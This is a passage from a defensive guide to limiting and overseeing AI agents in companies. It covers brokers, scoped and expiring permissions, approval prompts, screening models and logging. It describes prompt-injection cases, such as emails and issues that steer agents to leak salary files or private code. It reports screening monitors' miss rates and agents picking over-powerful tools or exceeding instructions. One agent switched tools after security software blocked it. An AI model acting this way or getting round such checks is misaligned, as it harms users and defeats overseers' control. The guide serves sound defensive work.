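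An agent can leak anything it has read, so it is useful to limit the data returned to it. For invoices, a good way to do this is to have a sub-agent read the text from strangers and return only a few fields to the main agent. The sub-agent has no tools that a hidden instruction could misuse. The main agent should still treat the returned fields as untrusted.

### Short-lived tokens and credential brokers

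A token that expires quickly is less useful to a thief. According to Parkinson and colleagues, GitHub already offers installed apps tokens that last one hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. If the tokens stolen in the Nx attack had lasted only an hour, they would have expired long before GitHub revoked them. Quick expiry doesn't help much against an agent that misuses the token immediately, because a program can delete a great deal in a few seconds.

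Some services can also use a method called DPoP to tie a token to a cryptographic key, so that a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Hagverdiyev included DPoP among the narrower arrangements, but it prevented no more harmful actions than an ordinary narrow token did. This makes sense because a misled agent still has the key.

A credential broker holds the token so that the agent never sees it. The agent sends the broker a request, such as one to list the issues in one repository. If the agent's permissions allow it, the broker adds the token, forwards the request to the service and returns the answer without the token. The agent therefore can't copy the token into a file or a message, or use it to make requests that the broker would refuse.

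A broker can also enforce limits that a service's own tokens lack. At Railway, for example, it could have let the agent manage domains but refused every request to delete a volume. The broker has to run somewhere the agent can't change it, preferably on another machine, as the gateway in *aiAuthZ* does. It also needs strong protection, because it may hold the credentials of every agent in the company.

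A broker that forwards every request gives the agent as much power as holding the token would. It also can't control credentials the agent finds elsewhere, so the administrator still has to remove forgotten keys from the laptop and keep the agent out of the user's browser sessions.

*Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Microsoft is adding controls to its products that grant an agent access for each task and restrict that access if the agent's risk score rises.

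### Predicting permissions from the request

Companies usually assign permissions by role, because reviewing an employee's access before every task would take too long. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that setting permissions for each task is practical with agents, because their tasks arrive as text, and a program can read a task and predict the permissions it needs in a fraction of a second.

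Noyan tested the idea on 600 invented tasks from six departments of a fictional company, each labelled with the permissions it needed, of 15 possible. He trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks and used it to predict the permissions needed for the other 100. Each permission was worth one to three points depending on its risk, so an agent with all 15 had 31 points. Limiting agents to their department's role removed 27.9% of the points on average. Adding the model's predictions raised this to 84.4%.

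The 84.4% includes permissions that the tasks needed. The combined system denied at least one needed permission in 23% of tasks, and the model alone did so in 21%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should deny needed permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and meet a standard for precision. No version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, denied a needed permission in 11% of tasks, but it granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model.

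A single permission to read databases accounted for about a third of the remaining risk because it covered both harmless and sensitive records. Splitting that permission would probably help more than better predictions from a larger model. The test included only legitimate tasks, but a stranger who can write part of the task description, for example through a contact form, may be able to get the model to grant more permissions.

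Noyan also tried fixed rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and sending web requests. The rules added no benefit while the predictions worked. With the predictions switched off, the rules removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the risk points in three departments, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Most of the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions. Noyan suggests applying such rules only when an agent tries to use both, but did not test this.

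### Policies that change during the task

An agent often finds out what it needs only after it starts work. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a system that updates the agent's permissions as the task proceeds. In one example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, the agent may only search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to Slack, so a language model proposes letting the agent read mail and post to Slack. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that person.

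A separate program compares each new policy with the old one using formal logic. If the new policy only removes permissions, it takes effect immediately. If it adds any, someone has to approve it, unless the company has set Progent to refuse all additions. For example, if one of the messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the model may be fooled into proposing permission to send email, but the program detects the addition and holds it for approval.

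On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Only 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo required approval. *Bounded Agents* later used AgentDojo to compare its own system with a version of Progent that used handwritten policies, and no attack succeeded against either. Under attack, agents completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks with Progent, and 58.8% and 86.7% with the other system. A company choosing between such systems could reasonably pick the one that is easier to run.

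PAuth, the system in *Beyond OAuth*, has each service work out which requests the user's task should produce. Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi card balance from their Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. The customer signs the text, and both banks receive it. A language model at Chase translates it into a short program, and ordinary software uses that program to work out the expected payment.

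Citi reports a balance of $1,200 and signs the figure, so the agent can't alter it. When the agent requests a payment of $300 to Citi, Chase checks the signature, divides the balance by four and accepts the request. If the agent asks for $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the customer.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 legitimate tasks and 634 requests altered in ways such as changing the amount or recipient. It accepted every legitimate task and paused every altered request to ask the user. The researchers built this test themselves on top of AgentDojo and assumed that every task was unambiguous. PAuth also requires each service to install it, read the user's request and translate that request correctly, so a company can't use it with an outside service that hasn't adopted it.

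Many office tasks depend on details in a document. If the bookkeeper says "pay the attached invoice", PAuth can't derive the amount from the request, so it prompts the bookkeeper about the payment. Or the agent can read the invoice first and put the amount and recipient into the task for the bookkeeper to check and sign. The bookkeeper can then notice false bank details before the agent pays.

### Agents that choose more powerful tools than they need

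A policy often allows an agent several ways to do a task, and the agent may choose a more powerful one than necessary. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could complete the task. The ordinary tools sometimes failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted how often an agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all the ordinary ones.

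The six models that chose a powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios included Qwen3-8B, a small open model, at 64.9%. The rate was under 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Errors made this choice more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in five scenarios, but in 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably stop it from using unnecessarily powerful tools. One such method reduced a Qwen model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but raised its use of these tools from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at tool choice worked better, and reduced the rate for Qwen3-8B to 27%. Few companies will retrain a model, so most need a simpler remedy.

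One option is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this in October in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They used the same 544 scenarios, with eight models and 27,456 runs in total. In one scenario, an agent has to change an employee's manager in the company's records. It can use the normal personnel form or write directly to the database, which skips the usual checks. The researchers labelled the form "write, cost 3/10" and the database tool "administer, cost 8/10". Each ordinary tool failed on the first call and worked on the second.

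The labels helped most with Qwen3.5-397B, whose rate of choosing a powerful tool too early fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. A label giving each tool's response time didn't reduce the rate for any model, so the reduction came from the information about privilege. But the agent often tried all three ordinary tools once and then used a powerful one. The share of scenarios that Qwen3.5-397B completed without a powerful tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%.

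Adding an instruction to use the least powerful tool and to retry after an error raised that share to 51.1%. Even under their best condition, five of the eight models completed fewer than a third of the scenarios without a powerful tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the five, although it rarely used powerful tools. It usually tried each ordinary tool once and then reported that it couldn't finish. Many companies would prefer an unfinished task to a direct change to the database.

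Newer, stronger models may choose better. A company can easily add labels and an instruction, but someone other than the tool's publisher has to write the labels, because a publisher could describe a dangerous tool as harmless. If the normal form is always enough, removing the database tool is simpler and more reliable than asking the agent not to use it.

### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose a system called elastic least privilege, in which an agent starts with few permissions and draws on a budget to get more. A program called the issuer, which runs outside the model, supplies the credentials and tracks the budget.

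The agent always has a small set of permissions, its baseline, which doesn't use any of its budget. Its owner also sets an envelope, the most it can get without a change of policy. The company's security team sets a ceiling, which forbids certain operations and combinations regardless of the budget. In the researchers' example, the ceiling includes Meta's Rule of Two, so an agent can't combine untrusted input, sensitive data and an outside channel in the same session. Giving up a permission doesn't reset this check, because the model may still retain what it read.

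The agent borrows extra permissions on a lease. The lease can last up to 60 minutes divided by the permission's weight, which is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. A read permission therefore lasts up to an hour and a write permission up to 20 minutes. While the agent has extra permissions, they cost it a number of units per minute:

cost per minute = *s* × the sum of (*h* × *w*) over all the extra permissions

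Here *w* is a permission's weight, and *s* rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination. The formula is *s* = 1 / (1 − *φ*), where *φ* is the fraction of the combination already present. When a session has one of the three Rule of Two properties, *s* is 1.5. When it has two, *s* is 3, and the issuer refuses any permission that would add the third.

The factor *h* increases the number of units that repeated requests use. It starts at 1. In the example, each earlier request adds 0.25 to it, and that addition halves every 30 minutes. The budget holds up to 600 units and refills at five units a minute. If the budget runs out, the issuer withdraws everything above the baseline.

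**Fixing a build.** The researchers simulated a coding agent whose user has a public repository with a failing build. The agent can already read public issues, which count as untrusted input, so *s* is 1.5. It borrows permission to read the code, which uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Six minutes later, it has found the cause and borrows write access. Writing to a public repository counts as an outside channel, so *s* rises to 3. The second request has an *h* of about 1.22, so the new rate is 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3), or about 14 units a minute. After another six minutes, the agent finishes and gives up both permissions.

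The total is 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14, or about 93 units. If the agent had borrowed both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, the total would have been 240 units, at 12 units a minute. Most of the reduction comes from releasing the permissions early. If the agent had borrowed both at the start but released them after 12 minutes, the total would have been 144 units.

In another task, the agent summarises issues in a public repository, and one issue contains a prompt injection instructing it to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent requests access to one private repository after another. Its budget use rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute by the eighth, and the budget can't support a ninth. The issuer then sends the owner a single request covering 22 private repositories, which would look odd during an issue summary. About ten minutes later the budget runs out,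 and the agent loses access to all eight. The agent also tries twice to publish, but the ceiling blocks both attempts because the session has included private data.

These results are only an illustration, using numbers the researchers chose to make the system's behaviour visible. The researchers don't know whether a real agent would respond to the costs as the simulated one does. The study of tool labels gives some reason to doubt it, since labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. The ceiling and the budget would still apply to an agent that ignored the costs.

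The injected agent also read eight private repositories during a task that didn't require any. A token limited to reading issues would have prevented this. The budget is more useful when an agent's next task might need private code and the owner doesn't want to issue a new token for each task.

The ceiling can block legitimate work. For example, moving code from a private repository to a public one would need a special exception. An agent hijacked by prompt injection could also use up the whole budget, leaving nothing for the next task. Like a broker, the issuer cannot control tokens the agent finds elsewhere.

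### Can anyone know in advance what a task needs?

The main objection to these methods is that nobody can list the permissions a task needs before the agent has done some of the work. A developer who asks an agent to fix a failing build may not know whether the fault is in the code, a package or a server's settings. A policy written at the start has to cover all three, or it may stop the agent halfway. Noyan's result supports this, since even short, invented tasks often lacked a permission they needed.

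Sharma and colleagues reply that unclear requests are a separate problem. Even an agent told to "transfer exactly $100 to Bob" gets too much power under OAuth, so better authorisation would help whenever the task is clear. When it is unclear, they suggest that the agent restate the task for the user to confirm. This works for a payment but not for the failing build, because the user doesn't know what fixing it will require either.

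Shi and colleagues have a better reply for that case: the first policy can be incomplete if the agent can ask for more permissions. But those requests are hard to judge. In their example, Alice's to-do list and the stranger's instruction both arrive by email and lead the agent to request new permissions. Progent can tell that each request adds permissions, but not which one the user would want. The person approving the requests has to decide, and the 6% figure doesn't measure how well people would do this in an ordinary office.

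Restrictions can also depend on the task without being rewritten each time. Wu and colleagues modified skills so that excessive actions would run only for tasks that needed them. This cut excessive actions by 88.56%, and the agent still completed every legitimate task in the test. For example, a skill could send a report to an outside service if the user asked for that, but not if the user only wanted to see the report.

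The objection is weakest for repeated work. The bookkeeper totals supplier invoices every month, so the company can write the permissions once, test them on a copy of last month's files and correct any refusals. Microsoft recommends small roles, such as one for creating draft tickets, with extra permissions that expire when the work is done. Parkinson and colleagues suggest reviewing the log for permissions that an agent borrows repeatedly and asking the agent's owner whether to add them to the baseline. However, a permission that an agent often needs may still be unsafe for it to have all the time.

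For unfamiliar work, the agent can start with read access to the one repository or folder where the problem seems to be. An agent fixing a build can usually find the fault this way and then ask for permission to change a particular file. A company that grants too little access delays the developer by a few minutes, but it may not notice that it has granted too much until the agent misuses the extra access.

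## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

An agent that starts with little access will request more, and often a person has to decide whether to grant it. An approval prompt pauses the agent before an action so that someone can refuse the action. The access rules let the bookkeeper email anyone, so they can't stop the bookkeeper's agent from sending a file to the wrong address, but the bookkeeper can refuse when the prompt appears.

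Asking for approval works only if the person understands the request and still reads it. A request is hard to understand when it shows a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking.

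### Whether people read the prompts

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, where people stop paying attention after many requests. The figure alone doesn't prove that, because most requests are probably harmless and a careful user would approve those too. Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts it counted or how many of the approved actions were dangerous.

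Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97% and reports that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. So users don't approve everything, but they may reject a plan because they want a better one, not because they see a danger.

An experiment described in the same article gives better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

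The testers had little to lose because the project wasn't theirs, and developers may take more care with their own code. But even if developers rejected dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve more than half of them.

Surveys of people who work in software also suggest that many approve agents' requests without reviewing them closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permissions. Fewer than half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed the agent's code, so being careful with code doesn't necessarily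 mean being careful with actions.

Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents approved actions without close review more often than those who knew of none (70% against 43%). Knowing about incidents presumably doesn't make people careless, but the result gives little reason to expect a warning email to staff to solve the problem.

### A rule for sorting actions

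Since attention runs out, a company has to decide which actions deserve it. Three questions are enough for most cases:

- Can someone undo the action?
- Does its effect stay on this machine?
- Is it free of sensitive data?

If all three answers are yes, the agent can go ahead. If one answer is no, a rule or a screening model can decide. If two or more are no, a person should approve the action each time. The table applies these rules to ten common actions and counts the company's approved model provider as part of the machine.

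| Action | Can undo | Stays on machine | No sensitive data | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an ordinary project file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Go ahead |
| Edit a file that has a version history | Yes | Yes | Yes | Go ahead |
| Run tests in a sandbox | Yes | Yes | Yes | Go ahead |
| Permanently delete an ordinary local file | No | Yes | Yes | Rule: move it to the recycle bin instead |
| Install a package from the company's server | Not fully | Yes | Yes | Rule: reviewed versions only |
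| Upload ordinary code to the agent's own branch of a private repository | Yes | No | Yes | Rule: this repository only |
| Open an unfamiliar website | Yes | No | Yes | Screening model |
| Read the salary folder | No | Yes | No | Ask |
| Delete customer records in production | No | No | No | Ask |
| Send mail outside the company | No | No | Depends | Ask |

Reading the salary folder counts as an action that can't be undone, because nobody can make an agent unread a file. The rule differs most from people's instincts on read access, since 98.1% of the practitioners in the survey by Salerno and colleagues were more willing to grant an agent read-only access.

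The answers can change during a session. Once the agent has read the salary folder, opening an unfamiliar website no longer counts as free of sensitive data, because the web address could include a salary and send it outside the company. Two of the answers are now no, so a person should decide whether the agent opens the site.

Some actions should be banned rather than left to a person's approval. If a task never requires the agent to read saved passwords, a ban is safer than a prompt that a tired person might accept. Parkinson and colleagues likewise recommend either a ban or approval for each use when misuse can't be reversed.

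### Advance rules and grouped requests

According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, commercial agents often make users choose between frequent approval prompts and automated decisions they can't inspect. Rules set in advance might avoid this choice, because the user decides once and the software applies that decision from then on.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group was asked to approve every action, a second saw only the actions a model had flagged, and a third first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

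| Method | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model picks what to ask about | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Rules set by the user | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The rules did worst because people avoided deciding in advance. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When asked to approve actions they hadn't requested, they approved two-thirds of them.

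Nothing real was at stake, and some of these actions were harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone let the assistant do. Still, the result suggests that a company should write the rules itself and use "ask" sparingly.

Rules can also be too broad. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI let its Codex agent run any command beginning with "python". Since a Python program can do almost anything, that rule removes most of the protection. Other rules can't be written as patterns. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) gives the example of "never commit secrets", which depends on what a file contains, while the patterns can match only things like commands, file paths and web domains.

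Software could instead learn from a user's answers. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) surveyed 205 users about sharing data with agents and built a preliminary model to predict their choices. But if people approve requests out of fatigue, a model trained on those approvals will learn to predict choices that don't reflect what they want. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

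Grouping requests reduces interruptions and can reveal a pattern, as with the single request for 22 private repositories in the simulation by Parkinson and colleagues. But a long list can hide one bad item among good ones, so a group should contain only requests of the same kind. Asking for approval at points during the task can also be better than waiting until the end. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred this.

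### Making actions undoable

A person can review a reversible action afterwards, when its effect is visible. Railway's delay on deletions allows this kind of review. Ordinary computers could do much more to make actions reversible. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered from the harm, 40% involved a permanent loss.

YoloFS is a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It saves a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed. It prompts the user only about access that the rules don't already settle, such as reading an SSH key.

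The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command also did hidden damage. In one, for example, a code-checking program deleted source files. Claude Code on its own let the damage happen in ten tasks. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it took the changes for normal behaviour, but the user could still have rejected them.

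On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS reduced approval prompts from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, and the agent succeeded about as often. Codex also averaged 0.4, because it prompts the user only when a command has to run outside its sandbox.

YoloFS runs only on Linux and covers only files. An office can get some of the same benefit from version history, a recycle bin and a mail system that saves the agent's messages as drafts. None of these can recall a sent message, so sending mail still needs approval.

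### Using a second model to screen actions

A second model can review approval requests instead of the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, file reads and edits inside the project go ahead, and a screening model checks most other actions. A quick first check stops any doubtful action, and a slower second check reviews those actions again.

Anthropic tested the two checks on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. The first check alone wrongly stopped 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together stopped 0.4%. But in 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond its instructions, adding the second check raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two checks together could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

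In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it took a user's request to clean up a proposed code change as permission for the agent to overwrite the project's history.

Codex has a similar reviewer for actions outside its sandbox. The table gives the published miss rates for both products.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
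|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real cases of exceeding instructions | 17% |
| Anthropic: 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% |
| Anthropic: the commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Trębacz and colleagues: synthetic cases of exceeding instructions | 9.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues: synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |

Each company wrote its own tests, so the rates can't be used to rank the two products. The false-alarm rates aren't quite comparable either. OpenAI's reviewer refused 0.9% of requests that users had approved, but some of those users may have been wrong to approve them.

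OpenAI and Anthropic both sell agents that are more useful when they interrupt people less, but both also publish warnings. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that nobody should treat the reviewer as a guarantee. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer doesn't check routine actions inside the sandbox, so it would miss an agent deleting the project's own files. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

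That advice doesn't fit well with the testers' results. The screening model missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those 116, so having an inattentive person review commands as well as the model adds very little protection. Fewer approval requests should help, but even early in a session the testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands, so each request also has to make the danger easier to see.

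A company that wants people to approve certain actions in Claude Code has to configure the tool to require approval. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan by November.

### What the request should contain

If a malicious email misled the bookkeeper's agent into asking for permission to "send the monthly summary to our auditor", the bookkeeper would probably agree. But the bookkeeper can't rely on that description, because whoever steers the agent also controls what it writes. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend building the approval request from facts held by the program that issues permissions, such as the user's task and the access requested.

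For the email, the mail system could supply most of the facts:

- **Task:** total last month's supplier invoices.
- **Action:** send one message with one attachment.
- **Recipient:** the full address, which nobody at the company has written to before.
- **Attachment:** a file from the salary folder.
- **Earlier in this session:** the agent read mail from outside the company.
- **Undo:** not possible after sending.

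The bookkeeper can now see that the action has nothing to do with invoices. Some of these facts still contain text that a stranger chose, such as a file name or the name displayed beside an email address, so the request should show the real address and mark such text clearly. The request also has to appear where the agent can't answer it, because an agent that controls the mouse could otherwise click "allow" itself.

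Screening models need the same protection. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations before its model judges an action, so that they can't persuade the model to approve it. It also removes the results of tool calls, where injected instructions usually arrive. The drawback is that if a user says "cancel my job", the model can't check whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

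By contrast, *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Codex reviewer also reads shortened tool results and can look things up. This gives it more facts to check but also exposes it to text from strangers. As the paper's title indicates, checkers do better with an explicit statement of what the user authorised. People probably would too, which is a good reason to put the task at the top of the approval request.

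### How many prompts each policy produces

Trębacz and colleagues report that in a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 went outside the sandbox. The reviewer refused seven of these, and three ended with a question to the user. At the same rate, a developer's agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would go outside the sandbox 72 times a day.

The remaining numbers are invented. Rules set in advance settle 48 of the 72 actions. Another 18 get one "no" answer to the three questions, and six get two or more.

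| Policy | Decisions a day for the developer |
|---|---|
| Ask before every edit and command | 600 |
| Ask only outside the sandbox | 72 |
| The same, with advance rules | 24 |
| The same, with requests grouped in fours | 6 |
| Screening model for all 72 | 0.3 |
| Three questions: rules for 48, screening model for 18, developer for 6 | About 6 |
| The same, after making two of the six undoable | About 4 |

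The first policy resembles Claude Code's older default, which asked before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The people who approved every action in Yan's study spent about eight seconds on each. At that speed, 600 prompts take 80 minutes. If they all come in one long session, 550 of them come after the fiftieth prompt, when the testers were refusing only about one dangerous command in 20.

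If the screening model checks every action, the developer gets about one question every three days, but any dangerous action the model misses goes ahead unseen. Grouping and the three questions both produce about six decisions, but grouping may place a request to delete customer records among requests involving three unfamiliar websites. The three questions leave the developer with only the serious requests and enough time to spend a minute on each.

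## Logging, detecting and testing what the agent does

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent emails a salary file to a stranger without asking for approval. The mail server records the bookkeeper as the sender, so an investigator with only that record can't tell whether the bookkeeper or the agent sent the message.

### Tracing an action to the agent and the task

If the agent has its own account, the log shows that the agent acted, but not who set the task. When one person authorises one agent, a token that names both the agent and the user identifies both. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that no production system can prove who authorised the final action when that agent passes work to a second agent, and the second to a third. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a 2026 survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their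 systems.

Even a log with both names may not show which task an action belonged to. Suppose the agent is totalling invoices and preparing a salary report at the same time, and the log shows one email with an attachment. Either task could have led to it. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove that ordinary logs can't, in general, be used to work out which task an action belonged to. Their proof is that if nothing in the log depends on the task, more than one way of dividing the actions between tasks will fit the log.

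One proposed gateway attaches an identifier to each tool call, showing which grant of authority the agent is using, and links the identifiers of sub-agents to the original one. An investigator can then list the tool calls made under one grant. But if a malicious email steers the agent during an invoice task, the resulting actions have the same identifier as the legitimate ones, because the identifier doesn't show what the user wanted. Actions that bypass the gateway have no identifier.

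The laptop's own records can show which program started each process, so they can connect a deleted file to the agent. They don't normally include the user's request. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that adds this information. Once an hour, it collects the session histories that Cursor, Cline and Claude Code save on employees' laptops, including prompts and tool calls. An agent with the user's rights may be able to change these files before the system collects them. The files also contain confidential work, so Uber removes secrets where possible and lets only security staff read the rest.

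Microsoft recommends that each log entry include the agent, the user, the permissions in effect, the resource and the action, plus an identifier that links the agent's request to the service's record of it. A log of only the model's replies is useless for an investigation. Entries should also give details such as a message's recipient, because "sent an email" doesn't show whether it went to a colleague or a stranger.

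Digital signatures can show that nobody has altered a log, but not that it records every action. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) recommends comparing the agent's log with a record that the agent doesn't write, and checking each for entries missing from the other. For email, this record could be the mail gateway's log. If the gateway logged a message from the agent that the agent's log lacks, the agent's log is incomplete. If a message appears only in the agent's log, it may never have left the company, or may have left by another route.

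Approvals need the same check. In an example that Zhao and colleagues constructed, a firm's policy is that a person must approve every external email. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window for one message, but the server that issues approvals has no approval for that recipient and attachment. The message therefore breaks the policy despite the logged confirmation.

### What endpoint detection overlooks

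Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software looks for known malicious files and for behaviour typical of intruders, such as a word processor starting a shell. A coding agent is usually a signed program from a known company, and it starts shells in normal use. When it uses a valid login, its requests to online services also look ordinary. The email with the salary file might therefore not set off an alarm.

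EDR software raises alerts about some harmless agents. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines a week of alerts from Windows computers in June 2026. Measured by the number of machines affected, 56.2% of the blocked actions involved access to credentials and 28.8% involved running programs or commands. These percentages cover only alerts, so they don't show how often agents cause one. In one case, Codex tried to download Python from its official website with a Windows tool that attackers often misuse. When Sophos' software blocked it, the agent tried variations for ten minutes and then switched to another such tool.

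An administrator can watch for four kinds of activity, though each can be innocent:

| Activity | Example worth checking | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Child processes | The agent starts a program that adds an item to the laptop's start-up list | The user asked for a background service |
| Reads of credential files | The invoice agent opens the browser's password store | A browser tool is logging in to a supplier's site |
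| New network destinations | The agent connects to an address that nobody at the company has used | A new supplier or package source |
| Unusual volume | The agent opens 400 personnel files instead of the usual ten | The annual pay review |

Elastic has ready-made rules for some of these. *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* covers credential files, SSH keys, browser data and shell settings, and *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* covers connections from Macs to new destinations. The company also needs logs from the online services it uses, because an agent can export a customer list through the browser without opening any unusual file on the laptop.

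A single alert is often not enough to establish what happened. In July 2026 the security company Elastic investigated a developer's Mac on which a Claude Code session had made a local program reachable from the internet, sent a password to its public address and installed start-up items to keep the connection open. The technical records were consistent both with the developer using the agent to manage a private dashboard and with someone setting up a way into the machine. Elastic advises against closing such alerts automatically just because a trusted agent started the processes.

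Uber's system has a language model compare the agent's actions with the user's request. In a benchmark, it detected 28 of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms in 260 harmless tasks. It caught only one of the five attacks that abused permissions, the type most relevant to an agent with its user's access rights. In daily use on more than 7,200 computers, 49% of the alerts that analysts reviewed were false. Another 17% were correct, but Uber's own security testers triggered most of them.

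Detection can also come too late. Li and colleagues found that by the time an alert appeared, an exposed credential had often already left the company. Uber therefore added a check that scans prompts before they go to the model. It correctly identified 206 credentials and wrongly flagged six other strings, but these figures don't show how many credentials it missed.

### Finding agents nobody approved

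A company can monitor only the agents it knows about. In May, Microsoft (2026) released Agent 365, its service for managing agents, and let customers in an early-access programme find OpenClaw on Windows computers and block common ways of running it. According to Cloud Wars, the service's register shows each agent's publisher, how many devices it is on and when the last scan took place.

The discovery feature in Microsoft's security software, Defender, now covers many more products, including Claude Code, Cursor and ChatGPT's desktop app. Microsoft describes the feature as a preview. It also finds MCP settings and maps the resources each agent's user can access. The map is based on the user's permissions, so it could miss other credentials the agent could use, such as a colleague's password saved in a spreadsheet.

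A list of AI products won't identify an agent that an employee wrote in a few dozen lines of Python. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) explains that behaviour alone won't either, because an ordinary automation script may keep the same kind of connection open and run the same commands while communicating with a package registry instead of a language model. Canale and Soulis's free program, Agent Detector, therefore checks both what a process does and which service it is connected to.

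The researchers tested the program five times on 12 simulated agents. It found all 12 in most runs and flagged none of nine harmless workloads. By contrast, two rules based only on behaviour flagged all three scripts designed to behave like agents. The program missed an agent that ran for five seconds between scans, one inside WSL 2 and one that reached its model through an unknown intermediary. It will probably do worse elsewhere, because the test used one laptop and the researchers corrected the program after seeing earlier results.

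There seems to be no independent test of how many local agents Microsoft's product finds. Canale and Soulis compare its design with that of other approaches, but not its measured performance. AV-Comparatives' *EDR Detection Validation 2026* (2026) tests whether security products detect a 14-step attack, which is a different ability from finding agents. A company can run its own small test by putting a listed agent, an unlisted one and a home-made script on a spare laptop, with another copy of the script inside WSL. It can then check which ones appear in the register.

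### An acceptance test

Before giving an agent to staff, a company can test it on a spare laptop with the same settings as theirs, using test accounts with no real data. The testers should decide beforehand which results would stop the release.

1. **Plant dummy secrets.** Put marked passwords, keys and files in the places where the inventory found real ones. A dummy key should give access to nothing but raise an alert when someone uses it.
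2. **Run ordinary tasks.** Give the agent work that its users will really ask for. Record which files and services it touches, what the controls refuse, how often it asks for approval and how long it takes.
3. **Repeat the tasks with test instructions.** Put these in emails, documents and web pages that the agent will read. Each should ask for something harmless but outside the task, such as sending a marked file to an address the company owns.
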